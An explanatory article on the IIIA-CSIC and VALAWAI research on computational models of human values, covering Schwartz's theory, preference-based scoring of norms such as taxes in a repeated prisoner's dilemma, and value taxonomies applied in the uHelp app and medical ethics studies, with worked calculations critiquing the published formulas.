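# Computational models of human values from IIIA-CSIC and the VALAWAI project

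## Values, norms and the Barcelona research programme

A computational model of human values is a formal description of what people consider desirable, such as fairness, privacy or comfort, that a program can reason with. Given such a model, a program can calculate which of two rules does more for fairness. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona (IIIA-CSIC), a centre of the Spanish National Research Council, have worked on these models since at least 2019. In recent years they have done so partly within VALAWAI, a project funded by the European Union. Their work addresses the value alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems whose behaviour accords with human values.

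Nardine Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, observes that AI researchers have usually specified values through labels such as "fairness", without formally defining them. *Position* (2024), which reviews the alignment literature, finds the values in earlier studies "often ambiguous and inconsistent". This is a practical problem because a machine can only check conditions that somebody has spelled out, and people disagree about what those conditions should be.

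Osman lists the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index as a few of the many formulas for equality of incomes. The Gini index takes account of the differences between all incomes in a population, while the Palma ratio divides the income share of the richest tenth by that of the poorest 40 per cent. If a small tax reform moves money from people in the eighth income decile from the bottom to people in the fifth, the Gini index falls, indicating greater equality, but the Palma ratio does not change. Two programs could both use the label "equality" and produce different results for the same reform, because the label does not specify the value's semantics, which is the concrete, computable meaning that somebody gives the value in one setting.

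### What the models take from psychology

The Barcelona researchers take their notion of a value from social psychology. The models in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) draw most on the theory of basic human values by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Position* gives Schwartz's definition of a value as a belief about "desirable end states or modes of conduct" that reaches beyond particular situations and guides how people choose and judge. Researchers still use the theory with current systems. *AI and My Values* (2026), which studies whether language models can work out people's values from casual conversation, adopts Schwartz's shorter definition of values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance".

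The models use each part of the definition. Because values transcend situations, fairness can be the same value in a tax system and a hospital ward even though its semantics changes. Values also serve as standards. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz places the theory in a tradition that treats values as the criteria people use to evaluate actions, people and events, and one can try to express a criterion as a formula. Because people care about some values more than others, a model can also assign each value a number for its importance. The formulas have no term for emotion, although Schwartz describes values in *Understanding values* as beliefs bound up with emotion.

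The theory sorts values into ten types arranged in a circle. Self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and stimulation (novelty and excitement) make up openness to change. Hedonism comes next, followed by achievement and power, which make up self-enhancement. Security, conformity and tradition follow and make up conservation. Benevolence (care for the people one knows) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) make up self-transcendence and complete the circle, with universalism next to self-direction.

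Neighbouring value types on the circle are easy to pursue together, while types on opposite sides tend to clash. According to Schwartz (2022), people almost everywhere experience conflicts between power and universalism, and between tradition and hedonism. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) applies this to AI: an action in pursuit of any value has consequences that conflict with some other values and agree with others. A program that maximises one value should therefore be expected to set back others. How much that harm matters depends on whose values they are, since findings from 82 countries show that individuals rank the ten types very differently, even though the average rankings of most societies are similar.

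The number of values isn't fixed at ten. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) divides the same circle into 19 values and reports support for the finer division from 6,059 people in ten countries. *Identifying human values from goal models* (2023), a software engineering study, uses 52 individual items that Schwartz identified under the ten types. But even these items are labels like "equality", so the problem with labels remains. People building a machine can take the structure of a value system (the values a person or group holds, with their relative importance) from psychology, but they have to define the semantics themselves.

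### Agents, norms and states of the world

A multi-agent system is a set of people or programs that act in a shared environment and affect one another. For example, three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Carla, share one charger for their electric cars, and one evening they all come home with empty batteries. The charger runs for 12 hours overnight, serves one car at a time and adds 10 km of range per hour. The next day, Ana has to drive 80 km, and Ben and Carla have to drive 20 km each.

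To reason about this, a computer needs a transition system, which describes the world as states, actions, and the moves between states that the actions cause. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) defines it as a triple (*S*, *A*, *T*). In the charging example, a state records each car's range and which car is on the charger. The actions are plugging in, unplugging and waiting. If Ben's car charges for an hour, the world moves from a state in which the car has 0 km of range to one in which it has 10 km. A chain of moves is a path, and one night is a path of twelve hourly steps.

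A norm is a rule, set by a designer or an authority, that changes what agents may do or what follows from their actions. With no norm in place, Ben gets home first, leaves his car on the charger until morning and gets all 120 km. If the company that runs the charger cuts off the current to each car after four hours, Ben can still leave his car plugged in, but from the fifth hour on the same action leads to a different state. *Measuring Value Alignment* calls the result of applying a set of norms *N* to the world a "normative world", which has its own transitions, *T*<sub>*N*</sub>. A norm doesn't have to block anything. A fee of €5 for each hour after the fourth would let Ben stay but make staying expensive. A normative system is the set of norms that the company applies together, with every number in them fixed, so changing the cap from four hours to five produces a different normative system.

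Suppose the company is also considering another norm, under which the app allots hours according to the trip that each neighbour declares for the next day. If everyone declares truthfully and uses their share, the nights end like this:

| Norm | Hours for Ana, Ben, Carla | Range in the morning (km) | Equal hours? | Everyone can make their trip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 12, 0 | 0, 120, 0 | No | No |
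| Four-hour cap | 4, 4, 4 | 40, 40, 40 | Yes | No |
| Hours by declared trip | 8, 2, 2 | 80, 20, 20 | No | Yes |

The cap is the fairer norm if fairness means equal hours. If fairness means that everyone can get where they need to go, the other norm is fairer, because the cap leaves Ana 40 km short. The transition system determines what each norm would lead to, and the semantics of the value determines how fair those outcomes are.

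The example also shows why a platform would work through norms. The company can't read Ben's mind, and if he has handed his charging over to a program, it probably can't read that program's code. But it can observe the plug and the meter, and change what happens there. The cap requires only a clock, while the second norm in the table is weaker in this respect because Ben can declare an 80 km trip he doesn't intend to make. Montes and Sierra (2020) accordingly describe norms as "the essential tools to supervise and limit autonomous agents' behaviour". Osman divides the research field similarly, with people who study the alignment of a single agent looking at how it makes decisions and people who study groups of agents looking at the norms. Two other IIIA researchers, Noriega and Plaza, also treat the alignment of collective coordination and the alignment of individual actions as separate problem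 settings.

All of this rests on the assumption that a norm or an action is as good as the states it leads to, a view philosophers call consequentialism. Osman states this explicitly for norms, whose alignment with a value depends on how far they promote that value in future states of the world. Osman also applies it to medicine, where an action that leads to the patient suffering is not aligned if comfort matters most.

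The assumption that policies can be judged by the states they produce can lead a model to overlook deception. If the company gets Ben off the charger after two hours by having the app display a false fault message, the batteries may be just as full by morning as they would have been under an openly announced two-hour limit. A model whose states record only kilometres would then score the two policies identically. Most people would object to the lie, and Schwartz's definition supports their objection because it counts modes of conduct as well as end states. A designer can repair the model by adding a state variable that records whether anyone has been deceived, so the assumption is less narrow than it first looks. But the repair only works for things the designer thought to record. Unless the designer gives honesty absolute priority, it also treats deception as something to weigh against kilometres,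 which is not how someone who thinks lying is simply wrong would describe their view.

### IIIA-CSIC, VALAWAI and value awareness

IIIA-CSIC is a public research centre on the campus of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, it dates from 1994, has 97 full-time staff and includes multi-agent systems among its core areas. Its first formal model of value alignment predates VALAWAI. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) represents values as preferences and uses them to compute how well a norm aligns with a value. Sierra and colleagues wrote the paper for a 2019 workshop on responsible AI agents and posted it online in October 2021. VALAWAI's European grant became public only in April 2022, so other money must have paid for the model.

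VALAWAI stands for Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence. The European Innovation Council, the EU body behind the grant, puts the EU contribution at €3,926,432 and names the Spanish National Research Council as coordinator. Carles Sierra, the director of IIIA, leads the project, which IIIA-CSIC dates from 2022 to 2026. Hospital del Mar Research Institute's *European Support for Validating Artificial Intelligence Tools Sensitive to Human Values* (2022) announced a four-year plan with three application areas, which VALAWAI's *Acknowledgements* match to the partners:

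- **Social media.** Sony Europe leads work on detecting moral values in posts and on tools for monitoring public debate.
- **Social robots.** The Italian Institute of Technology and Ghent University study how people interact with robots, with the aim of keeping the robots' behaviour within ethical norms.
- **Medical decisions.** IIIA and the Hospital del Mar institute in Barcelona, which with its hospital manages nearly €950,000 of the grant, build tools that inform doctors how well an action or a whole treatment protocol accords with given values.

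A sixth partner, Studio Stelluti, handles dissemination. According to *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions* in CORDIS, the EU's research database, the partners are building a software toolbox based partly on an "architecture for consciousness". This architecture is inspired by the Global Neuronal Workspace, a model based on neurophysiological and psychological evidence.

The formal models of values are one strand of this work, and the partners do not all use the same psychological theory. *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, by Prevedello, Gravino and colleagues (2025) on the Sony team, uses Moral Foundations Theory, which works with pairs such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal, while the IIIA modellers use Schwartz's theory. But the paper defines a moral value as a preference over states of the world, which is very close to the first IIIA model. Alongside its EU-funded work,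 the Barcelona institute ran VAE, a Spanish-funded project on value-awareness engineering, from 2022 to 2024 with a budget of €1.97 million.

CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, the progress report for October 2023 to March 2025, describes VALAWAI's applications as in the stage of focus groups, first data collection and preparations for experiments. DeepSync's *Conscious Machines?*, an interview with Luc Steels, who wrote the project proposal, reports that hospitals are already using prototypes, but gives no figures on how many doctors use them or what effect they have. The European Innovation Council's most recent account describes the project as nearing its final phase, with work remaining on consolidating the open-source toolbox and on validation in real settings. VALAWAI was still active in August 2026, when it supported the fourth international workshop on value engineering,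 in Bremen. VALE 2026's *Value Engineering in AI (VALE Track)* lists it together with a newer Spanish project, EVASAI.

Value awareness is the programme's unifying idea. In a paper posted in December 2025, Osman defines a value-aware AI as a system that "identifies and understands a human's value system", abides by it, and explains its own and others' behaviour in terms of those values. This requires more than alignment. The app that enforces the four-hour cap may serve fairness well, but it contains no representation of fairness and can't give fairness as a reason for cutting Ben off.

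Osman's definition also differs from the one in the project's official objective on CORDIS, in which the AI acquires and maintains a value system, uses it to decide which actions are morally acceptable, and is also aware of its users' values. In Osman's definition, the system abides by the human's values, and the wording does not exclude bad ones. IIIA-CSIC's *Ethics and AI* acknowledges this problem. It warns that people may reach unethical or illegal "wrongful agreements" and looks to ethics and legal studies for help.

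Osman turns the definition into a research roadmap with one part for each verb. Understanding covers learning which values people hold, giving those values a formal semantics, and combining individuals' value systems into one for a group or helping the group negotiate one. This part includes the taxonomies in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024). It also includes a study in which doctors at Hospital del Mar mark, for each patient case, whether an action promotes, demotes or does not affect each of four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. An algorithm then searches for the formulas that best fit the doctors' answers.

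Abiding by values covers decisions by single agents and the choice of norms for groups. Explaining is meant to help people as much as machines. For example, trainee firefighters have their own value systems, and fire departments in different places hold different values, so one application uses simulated emergencies to bring recruits closer to their department's values. This last part of the roadmap is also the least advanced. Osman calls research on value-based explanation underdeveloped and hopes to build it on the formal representation of values.

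## Values as preferences, and how a norm is scored

Earlier methods for choosing norms took as given how strongly each norm supports each value. Sierra and colleagues modelled values as preferences so that they could calculate this support from what happens when a norm is in force.

### Preferences between two states

The model starts from a function, Prf, which takes two states *s* and *s*′, one agent and one value, and returns a number from −1 to 1. A positive number means that the agent prefers *s*′ to *s* under this value, a negative number means the reverse, and 0 means indifference. Preferences are specific to each agent, so Ana and Ben can both care about privacy and still have different scores for the same change.

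A value's preference between states should depend only on the properties that matter to that value. For equality between men and women, Sierra and colleagues count equal salaries and equal parental leave as relevant, but not whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. They don't specify how to measure how fully a state has the relevant properties, or how to turn two such measurements into a preference, so whoever applies the model has to write that formula.

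The model also needs rules for combining preferences across several values and several people. It can combine each person's preferences across values first and then combine the results across people, or it can start by combining people's preferences for each value. Plain averages give the same result in either order, but other rules may not. Suppose the charging company moves a security camera from Ben's side of the car park to Ana's. Ana rates the move 0.8 on security and −0.4 on privacy, while Ben rates it −0.2 on security and 0.6 on privacy. The company averages across people but takes the lowest number across values, because it judges a change by its worst effect.

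If it combines each person's values first, it gets −0.4 for Ana and −0.2 for Ben, which average to −0.3, so the group opposes the move. If it averages across people first, it gets 0.3 for security and 0.1 for privacy, and the lower of these is 0.1, so the group supports the move. Averaging throughout gives 0.2 in either order, but a large gain on one value can then cancel a loss on another. Sierra and colleagues offer the average as an example and leave the choice of rule to future work.

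### From preferences to alignment

Sierra and colleagues write a norm as a logical formula that changes the transitions, as the four-hour cap did at the charger. To score a norm, one takes the world with the norm in force, lists every path through it, and works out the preference for every transition on every path. The alignment of the norm with the value is the average:

Algn = (sum of Prf over all transitions of all paths) ÷ (total number of transitions)

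A norm with a positive score is aligned with the value, and one with a negative score is misaligned. The relative alignment of two norms is the first norm's score minus the second's.

As paths get longer, there are soon too many to evaluate them all. Two players with two moves each can produce four combinations per round, so a ten-round game can follow more than a million paths. Sierra and colleagues therefore draw a random sample of *x* paths, all of length *l*, and divide the summed preferences by *x* × *l*.

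### Taxing the prisoner's dilemma

Their test case is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A state is the pair (*x*, *y*) of what players A and B have earned so far. The three norms are no tax, an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, and a flat tax of one third. The tax money leaves the game, so the players take home:

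| Norm | Both cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6 and 6 | 0 and 9 | 3 and 3 |
| Incremental tax | 3 and 3 | 0 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
| One-third tax | 4 and 4 | 0 and 6 | 2 and 2 |

Sierra and colleagues wrote four formulas for what A might mean by "equality". Let *g* be the gap between the players before a round, |*x* − *y*| ÷ max{*x*, *y*}, and *g*′ the gap after it. Let *a* be the share of A's new total that A earned in this round, and *b* the same share for B. In four cases, one player always made the same move while the other chose at random. For each case, they sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds and reported the order of the norms, without the scores:

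| What A prefers | Prf | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| More equal totals | *g* − *g*′ | Incremental tax first, the other two tied, in all four cases |
| More equal totals, if A's own gain is not lower | (1 − *g*′) × *a* | Incremental tax first when B always defects, otherwise all tied |
| A higher gain for A, if equality is not lower | *a*/2 − *b*/2 | Incremental tax first when B always defects, otherwise all tied |
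| A higher gain for A, regardless of equality | *a* | No tax, then one-third tax, then incremental tax when A always cooperates; all tied when B always cooperates; no tax and incremental tax tied for first when B always defects |

(The remaining case for the last formula, in which A always defects, contains a misprint.) Strong supporters of equality thus favour the incremental tax in every case, while moderate supporters favour it only when B always defects and so ends up ahead.

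The formulas don't always match their descriptions. Suppose both players defect, which brings them to (3, 3), and then A defects while B cooperates, which brings them to (12, 3). The players are now much less equal, so someone who wants a higher gain only "if equality is not lower" should dislike the change. But *a*/2 − *b*/2 gives +0.375, because it is positive whenever A's total grows faster than B's, even if A is already level or ahead. The formula (1 − *g*′) × *a* can never be negative, so on that reading no norm could count as bad for equality.

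### Two rounds by hand

The plain equality formula, *g* − *g*′, can be applied to two rounds in which A cooperates both times, while B cooperates and then defects. Both players start with nothing, so the initial gap is zero divided by zero and the formula is undefined. The natural convention is to set the gap to 0, since the players have equal amounts. Without a tax, the first round then scores 0 and the second scores 0 − 9/15 = −0.6, for an average of −0.30.

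| Norm | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | (6, 6) | (6, 15) | 9/15 = 0.6 | −0.30 |
| Incremental tax | (3, 3) | (3, 7) | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 | −0.286 |
| One-third tax | (4, 4) | (4, 10) | 6/10 = 0.6 | −0.30 |

The one-third tax ties with no tax because the gap is a ratio, and multiplying both totals by two thirds leaves a ratio unchanged. A flat 90 per cent tax would tie too. But B's lead in money shrinks from 9 to 6, so a person who cares about the size of the lead would rank the one-third tax above no tax.

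The incremental tax wins with a relative alignment of about 0.014 over no tax, yet its own score is negative. By the paper's reading of the sign, the best available norm is misaligned with equality. The reason is that the gap after one round is also the gap before the next, so along a path the middle terms cancel:

(*g*<sub>0</sub> − *g*<sub>1</sub>) + (*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>2</sub>) + … + (*g*<sub>*n*−1</sub> − *g*<sub>*n*</sub>) = *g*<sub>0</sub> − *g*<sub>*n*</sub>

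A norm's score depends only on the start and end of the game. If the players start level, *g*<sub>0</sub> is 0, so no norm can score above zero, and over ten rounds every score must lie between −0.1 and 0. If B takes 9 in the first round and A takes 9 in the second, the rounds score −1 and +1, and the game gets the same score as one in which nobody ever fell behind. Sierra and colleagues partly anticipate this when they suggest that one might prefer steady improvement to fluctuation, or give some states more weight than others.

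A tax of 100 per cent would do better than all three norms, because it would keep both players at (0, 0), with a score of 0. A defender of the model can reply that prosperity is a separate value, on which this tax would do terribly. That seems right to the extent that equality was never meant to be the only value, but the verdict then depends on the rule for combining values, which the model leaves open.

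Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, changed the equality formula because the game starts from what they call a "very peculiar position of perfect equality". Their formula, 1 − 2|*x*′ − *y*′| ÷ (*x*′ + *y*′), scores only the state that a round leads to. It is defined from the first round on, since every round of the untaxed game pays somebody. In the two-round example, it gives about 0.571 for both no tax and the one-third tax, and 0.6 for the incremental tax. The norms rank in the same order as before, but all three now count as aligned with equality.

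The formulas also raise doubts about two of the published rankings. When both players choose at random, Sierra and colleagues report a tie between all three norms on every reading, and explain that random play leads to an egalitarian society. The players earn the same on average, but individual games can still end unequally, and the model scores each game separately. Averaging *g* − *g*′ over the sixteen equally likely two-round games gives −0.231 for both no tax and the one-third tax, and −0.205 for the incremental tax. This difference is larger than the one when A always cooperates, a case where the paper reports a winner.

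The reported ranking of the norms is also doubtful under the selfish reading when A always cooperates. In that case the taxes only rescale A's earnings, so the norms should tie if A starts with nothing. The ranking would make sense if the players started with some money, but the paper doesn't give their starting totals.

### Players who respond to the norm

The model treats all transitions as equally likely. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, because norms make some states easier to reach than others and agents don't choose their actions at random. They suggest that anyone who knows the probabilities can give unlikely paths less weight, and they leave studying the effect of the assumption to future work.

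The repair is difficult because the probabilities depend on the norm. Without a tax, two players who cooperate earn twice as much as two who defect. Under the incremental tax, players earn 3 each whether both cooperate or both defect, so the tax removes the benefit of mutual cooperation. Defecting also remains the better move for each player under all three norms, whatever the other does. If both players therefore always defect, their totals stay equal and every norm scores 0. The incremental tax loses its lead once the players act on their incentives, which is awkward for a model that assumes norms work through incentives. Sierra and colleagues defend the example by saying that strategy was not its focus.

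Montes and Sierra studied strategy in the untaxed game the following year. They define an alignment equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium with alignment scores in place of payoffs, so no player can raise her own score by changing only her own strategy. They first looked at players who cooperate with a fixed probability. If both players care about equality, any pair of equal probabilities is an equilibrium, including the one where both always defect. If one cares about personal gain and the other about equality, both always defect in equilibrium, because the player who values equality does best by copying the selfish one.

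The result is better when A reacts to earlier moves, for example by repeating B's last move. If A then cares about equality, the equilibrium is lasting cooperation, even when B cares only about gain. Montes and Sierra left open how taxes would shift these equilibria. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) scores norms by final outcomes, and the agents in its example still don't adapt. Evaders always try to evade their taxes, and everyone else always pays. Montes and Sierra describe this as a simplification and say the method also works with agents that make complex decisions.

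### One scale for all values

Combining values also requires putting them on one scale. Sierra and colleagues accept this in a footnote, saying that consequentialism "eventually commits to commensurable values", but not to any particular way of adding them up. Montes and Sierra (2022) give a practical reason for keeping every value between −1 and 1: without bounds, it would be hard to tell which value a norm promotes more strongly.

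But scores on the same range can still be in different units. In the two-round game, the incremental tax scores 0.014 higher than no tax on the older equality formula and 0.029 higher on the newer one. Suppose the tax also lowers the privacy score by 0.02, because somebody has to inspect the players' earnings. If equality and privacy are simply averaged, no tax scores higher with the older formula and the incremental tax scores higher with the newer one, even though privacy is equally important in both cases. Osman describes later work in which agents reason about each other's values and judge a norm from other agents' points of view as well as their own. This may reduce the need for a single total, and could eventually help agents negotiate over norms.

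### Barez and Torr's version

Fazl Barez and Philip Torr, of the University of Oxford, reused the model in *Measuring Value Alignment*. They credit Sierra and colleagues, and their definitions of preferences, paths, normative worlds and relative alignment are very similar. They present the world as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They also average the preferences within each path before averaging across paths, so that longer paths no longer count for more than shorter ones. If one path has a single transition worth −0.6 and another has three worth 0 each, the original formula gives −0.15 and theirs gives −0.3. The two formulas give the same result when all paths have the same length.

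Barez and Torr's example is a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. A norm of always driving slowly keeps the car safe but scores 0 for safety because the formula measures change, which also explains the negative scores in the prisoner's dilemma. A norm of driving fast when safe scores about −0.22. Barez and Torr also list probabilities for the car's moves, such as 0.6 for an accident when an unsafe car drives fast. But their formula counts all paths equally, so making an accident a hundred times less likely would not change the score. They name path probabilities as a possible extension and say that the formalism still lacks empirical validation.

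They add that it cannot follow values that change over time. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) argue that a match between a system's norms and its members' values never lasts, because people join and leave, and both values and norms change. Keeping norms and values aligned would mean repeatedly refining the norms, and also influencing what members value.

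## Value taxonomies and the meaning of a value in context

Sierra and colleagues wrote four formulas for equality, but their model cannot record that all four are interpretations of one value, or which interpretation a particular group has adopted. Osman and d'Inverno's model records both by representing a value as a taxonomy, a graph that runs from a general idea such as fairness, through more specific ideas, to conditions that a computer can check. They posted the model in May 2023, published a conference paper and a much longer version in 2024, and posted the current revision of the shorter paper in February 2026.

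### Labels, properties and importance

Formally, a taxonomy is a triple (*N*, *E*, *I*). The nodes in *N* are either labels, such as "reciprocity", or properties, which are conditions that can be checked. Each edge in *E* runs from a more general node to a more specific one. The function *I* assigns a node a number for its importance or leaves its importance undefined. Osman and d'Inverno use numbers from −1, for a value the holder opposes, to 1, for a value of the highest importance.

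Their main example is uHelp, an IIIA app through which people find help in their own social network, such as someone to cover a shift or lend chairs for a party. Fairness came up as a value in design meetings with potential users, and its taxonomy looks like this:

- Fairness
  - Reciprocity
    - Balanced give and take
      - *p*<sub>1</sub>: a member's requests are in proportion to their offers of help
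      - *p*<sub>2</sub>: a member's requests are in proportion to the times somebody chose them to help
  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour
      - *p*<sub>3</sub>: tasks are spread evenly over the volunteers
    - Fitting reward (no property yet)

Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the app starts with *p*<sub>2</sub>. Some members keep volunteering but nobody picks them, so the app stops them from asking for help. The community then adds *p*<sub>1</sub> to give them credit for their offers.

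A node can have more than one parent. For instance, "equal treatment" is a more specific form of both social justice and equality. Property nodes cannot have children, because it would be odd for a concrete condition to be more general than an abstract idea, and placing one property above another would require a way to check that the upper one covers the lower.

A machine can only check properties, but Osman and d'Inverno say the labels help people deliberate. A new community that rejects *p*<sub>1</sub> can return to "fairness" and look for another way to define it, which a bare list of conditions wouldn't allow.

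### Why importance works like an average

Few people want to rate every node, so Osman and d'Inverno let them rate some and have an algorithm fill in the rest. The algorithm relies on coherence, the rule that a parent's importance must be an aggregate of its children's. The aggregation must be symmetric (the order of the children makes no difference), idempotent (if all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too), and monotonic (raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's).

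Idempotence and monotonicity keep a parent's importance between those of its least and most important children. For example, a parent might have three children with importances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If all three were 0.2, the parent would be 0.2 by idempotence, and raising two of them to their real values can't lower it, by monotonicity. By the same reasoning, the parent can't exceed 0.9. Together with symmetry, this makes the aggregation an averaging operator.

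That term covers more than the ordinary mean. The minimum, the median and the maximum also meet the three conditions, so the parent could still be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. Osman and d'Inverno use the ordinary mean, here about 0.53, as a simple implementation.

The algorithm also works downwards. If a parent has an importance of 0.6 and one of its two children has 0.8, the other child gets 0.4. But if the parent has 0.9 and one child has 0.1, the other would need 1.7, which is outside the scale, and the printed algorithm has no step that checks for this.

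### One value in two communities

When Osman and d'Inverno discussed uHelp with single parents from a Barcelona association, the parents understood fairness as balanced give and take, and didn't want members to keep asking for help without offering any. That rule would have been wrong for the next community, in which volunteers support older people, because the older members should be free to ask for help without volunteering. Fairness there came to mean an even workload for the volunteers.

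The model handles this with context-based taxonomies, which keep the nodes and edges of the general taxonomy but replace the importances. In the worked example, the older people's community gives *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> an importance of 0 and *p*<sub>3</sub> an importance of 0.9. After seeing the enlarged taxonomy, the single parents decide they care about workload too, and give *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub> importances of 0.8, 0 and 0.7.

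Zero is meant to mark a property as irrelevant in the context, but averaging counts it as a low rating. Osman and d'Inverno write that in the older people's taxonomy the upper nodes inherit the 0.9 from *p*<sub>3</sub>. But when their algorithm is run on the full graph, reciprocity gets 0 and fair treatment gets 0.9, so fairness gets their mean, 0.45. Fairness gets 0.9 only if the irrelevant branch is removed first.

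People within a community can also disagree. Who decides on the common taxonomy depends on the setting. A company might set it for a robot, an elected board for a hospital, and the users, by a vote, for an app. For combining individual ratings, Osman and d'Inverno point to a 2022 method by Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues, which can follow different ethical principles, from utilitarian to egalitarian. It treats the task as a regression problem, finding the number that minimises the sum of its distances from the members' ratings, with each distance raised to a power *p*.

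If three parents rate a property 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, setting *p* to 1 gives the median, 0.8, which favours the two who roughly agree. Setting it to 2 gives the mean, 0.6. As *p* grows, the largest distance counts for more, and the result approaches 0.5, which is within 0.4 of every parent's rating. Osman and d'Inverno would apply this to each property node and then fill in the nodes above. The method requires all members to share one graph, and combining whole taxonomies is left to future research.

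### Scoring behaviour against a taxonomy

To score how well some behaviour fits a taxonomy, one multiplies the importance of each property by its degree of satisfaction, adds up the products and divides by the number of properties. Osman and d'Inverno's example is a single parents' community that satisfies *p*<sub>1</sub> to a degree of 0.5 and *p*<sub>3</sub> to a degree of 0.9, with importances of 1 and 0.5:

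(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.475

The 2 in this calculation leaves out *p*<sub>2</sub>, which has an importance of zero. Yet the definition of a context-based taxonomy keeps every node, and Osman and d'Inverno describe pruning as an optional step that makes large taxonomies easier to view. If *p*<sub>2</sub> stays in the count, the score is 0.95 ÷ 3, or about 0.317. Hiding a node on a screen would thus raise a community's alignment by half. Dividing by the sum of the importances instead, as in a standard weighted average, gives about 0.633 with or without *p*<sub>2</sub>. (If some importances are negative, one would add up their absolute sizes.)

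Even with a weighted average, a value gains influence over the score by having more properties. If a community gives reciprocity and fair treatment 0.8 each, all three properties end up with 0.8, and reciprocity, which has two properties, supplies two of the three terms in the score. Adding another test for reciprocity would increase its influence even if nobody cared about it more. Averaging *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> first, then combining the result with *p*<sub>3</sub>, would avoid this.

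The property for give and take has a more basic fault. Osman and d'Inverno describe it as not asking for more help than one volunteers, but they define *p*<sub>1</sub> as requests ÷ offers > 1, which is true of members who ask for more than they offer. The formula for its degree of satisfaction has the same direction. It needs a maximum ratio, which the designer chooses. With a maximum of 5, it gives:

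| Requests | Offers | Ratio | Degree of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

A member who only gives gets the worst possible score, and the 0.5 in the worked example could describe a community with three requests for every offer. Both formulas still appear in the February 2026 revision. This is probably a slip, and inverting the fraction would stop the greedy behaviour that worried the single parents. But the inverted fraction wouldn't measure balance, because a member who gives five times as much as she takes would score higher than one who gives and takes equally. The formula 1 − |requests − offers| ÷ (requests + offers) is highest when the two are equal, but members who give more than they take score lower. An engineer would have to ask the parents whether they mean balance or generosity.

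The ratio is also ambiguous about whose requests it includes. If the app calculates it from a whole community's totals, a group can look perfectly balanced even when half its members only ask and the other half only give.

The formula for *p*<sub>3</sub> correctly gives a higher degree of satisfaction when the workload is more evenly split, but its result depends heavily on ε, a threshold for how far the workload may depart from an even split. If one volunteer does 40 per cent of the tasks and three others do 20 per cent each, the workload is about 0.054 away from an even split by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the measures that Osman and d'Inverno suggest. The degree of satisfaction is then 0.73 if ε is 0.2, 0.46 if ε is 0.1, and slightly negative if ε is 0.05, so the choice of ε determines whether this community counts as treating its volunteers fairly.

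### What the model takes from Schwartz

The taxonomy treats importance much as Schwartz does. In his surveys, people rate values from −1, for a value they oppose, to 7, for one of supreme importance. He calculates the importance of a value type as the average rating of the values in it. Osman and d'Inverno also keep his idea of grouping values, but they allow any number of levels, and degrees of opposition as well as support.

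They reject Schwartz's fixed, universal list. In their terms, Schwartz gives everyone the same nodes and edges and lets only the importances vary. In their own fieldwork, doctors at Hospital del Mar started from the four principles of medical ethics and then raised cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life, while firefighters in Costa Rica held very different values from firefighters in Catalonia. An open list can make comparison harder, though. Schwartz can compare people across countries because they all rate the same items, but two communities with different graphs may have little in common to compare.

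The taxonomy also doesn't preserve the circular structure of Schwartz's values. An edge can only express that one idea is more specific than another, so it can't express that power conflicts with universalism, or that universalism is close to self-direction, which belongs to a different family. A taxonomy can capture adjacency at most between neighbours that share a parent, although Osman and d'Inverno write that taxonomies capture relationships such as adjacency.

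A program can still find conflicts by calculating scores. If a new uHelp rule raises *p*<sub>1</sub> and lowers *p*<sub>3</sub>, the two properties conflict in that community, whatever the circle predicts. This may be enough for judging a rule that somebody has already proposed, but it's less useful for anticipating conflicts, since the program must first work out the effects of each rule. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions among related work a model by Karanik and colleagues that does use Schwartz's theory to determine how values interact.

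### Asking doctors what the principles mean

Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to agree on the ideas and engineers to write the properties. *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, describes an attempt to do this for medical ethics. The team held discussions with three doctors from Hospital del Mar over several months of 2023 and 2024.

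The model of beneficence and non-maleficence compares the patient's condition before and after a treatment. Doctors helped pick its 13 variables, including age, frailty, discomfort and the ability to manage daily activities. A function *g* scores the change in each variable, and a function *G* converts the sum of the scores into the alignment with the value. Higher numbers mean worse conditions, and the simplest *g* subtracts the new number from the old one. If an operation lowers a patient's dependence on others from 3 to 1 and raises her discomfort from 1 to 2, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1.

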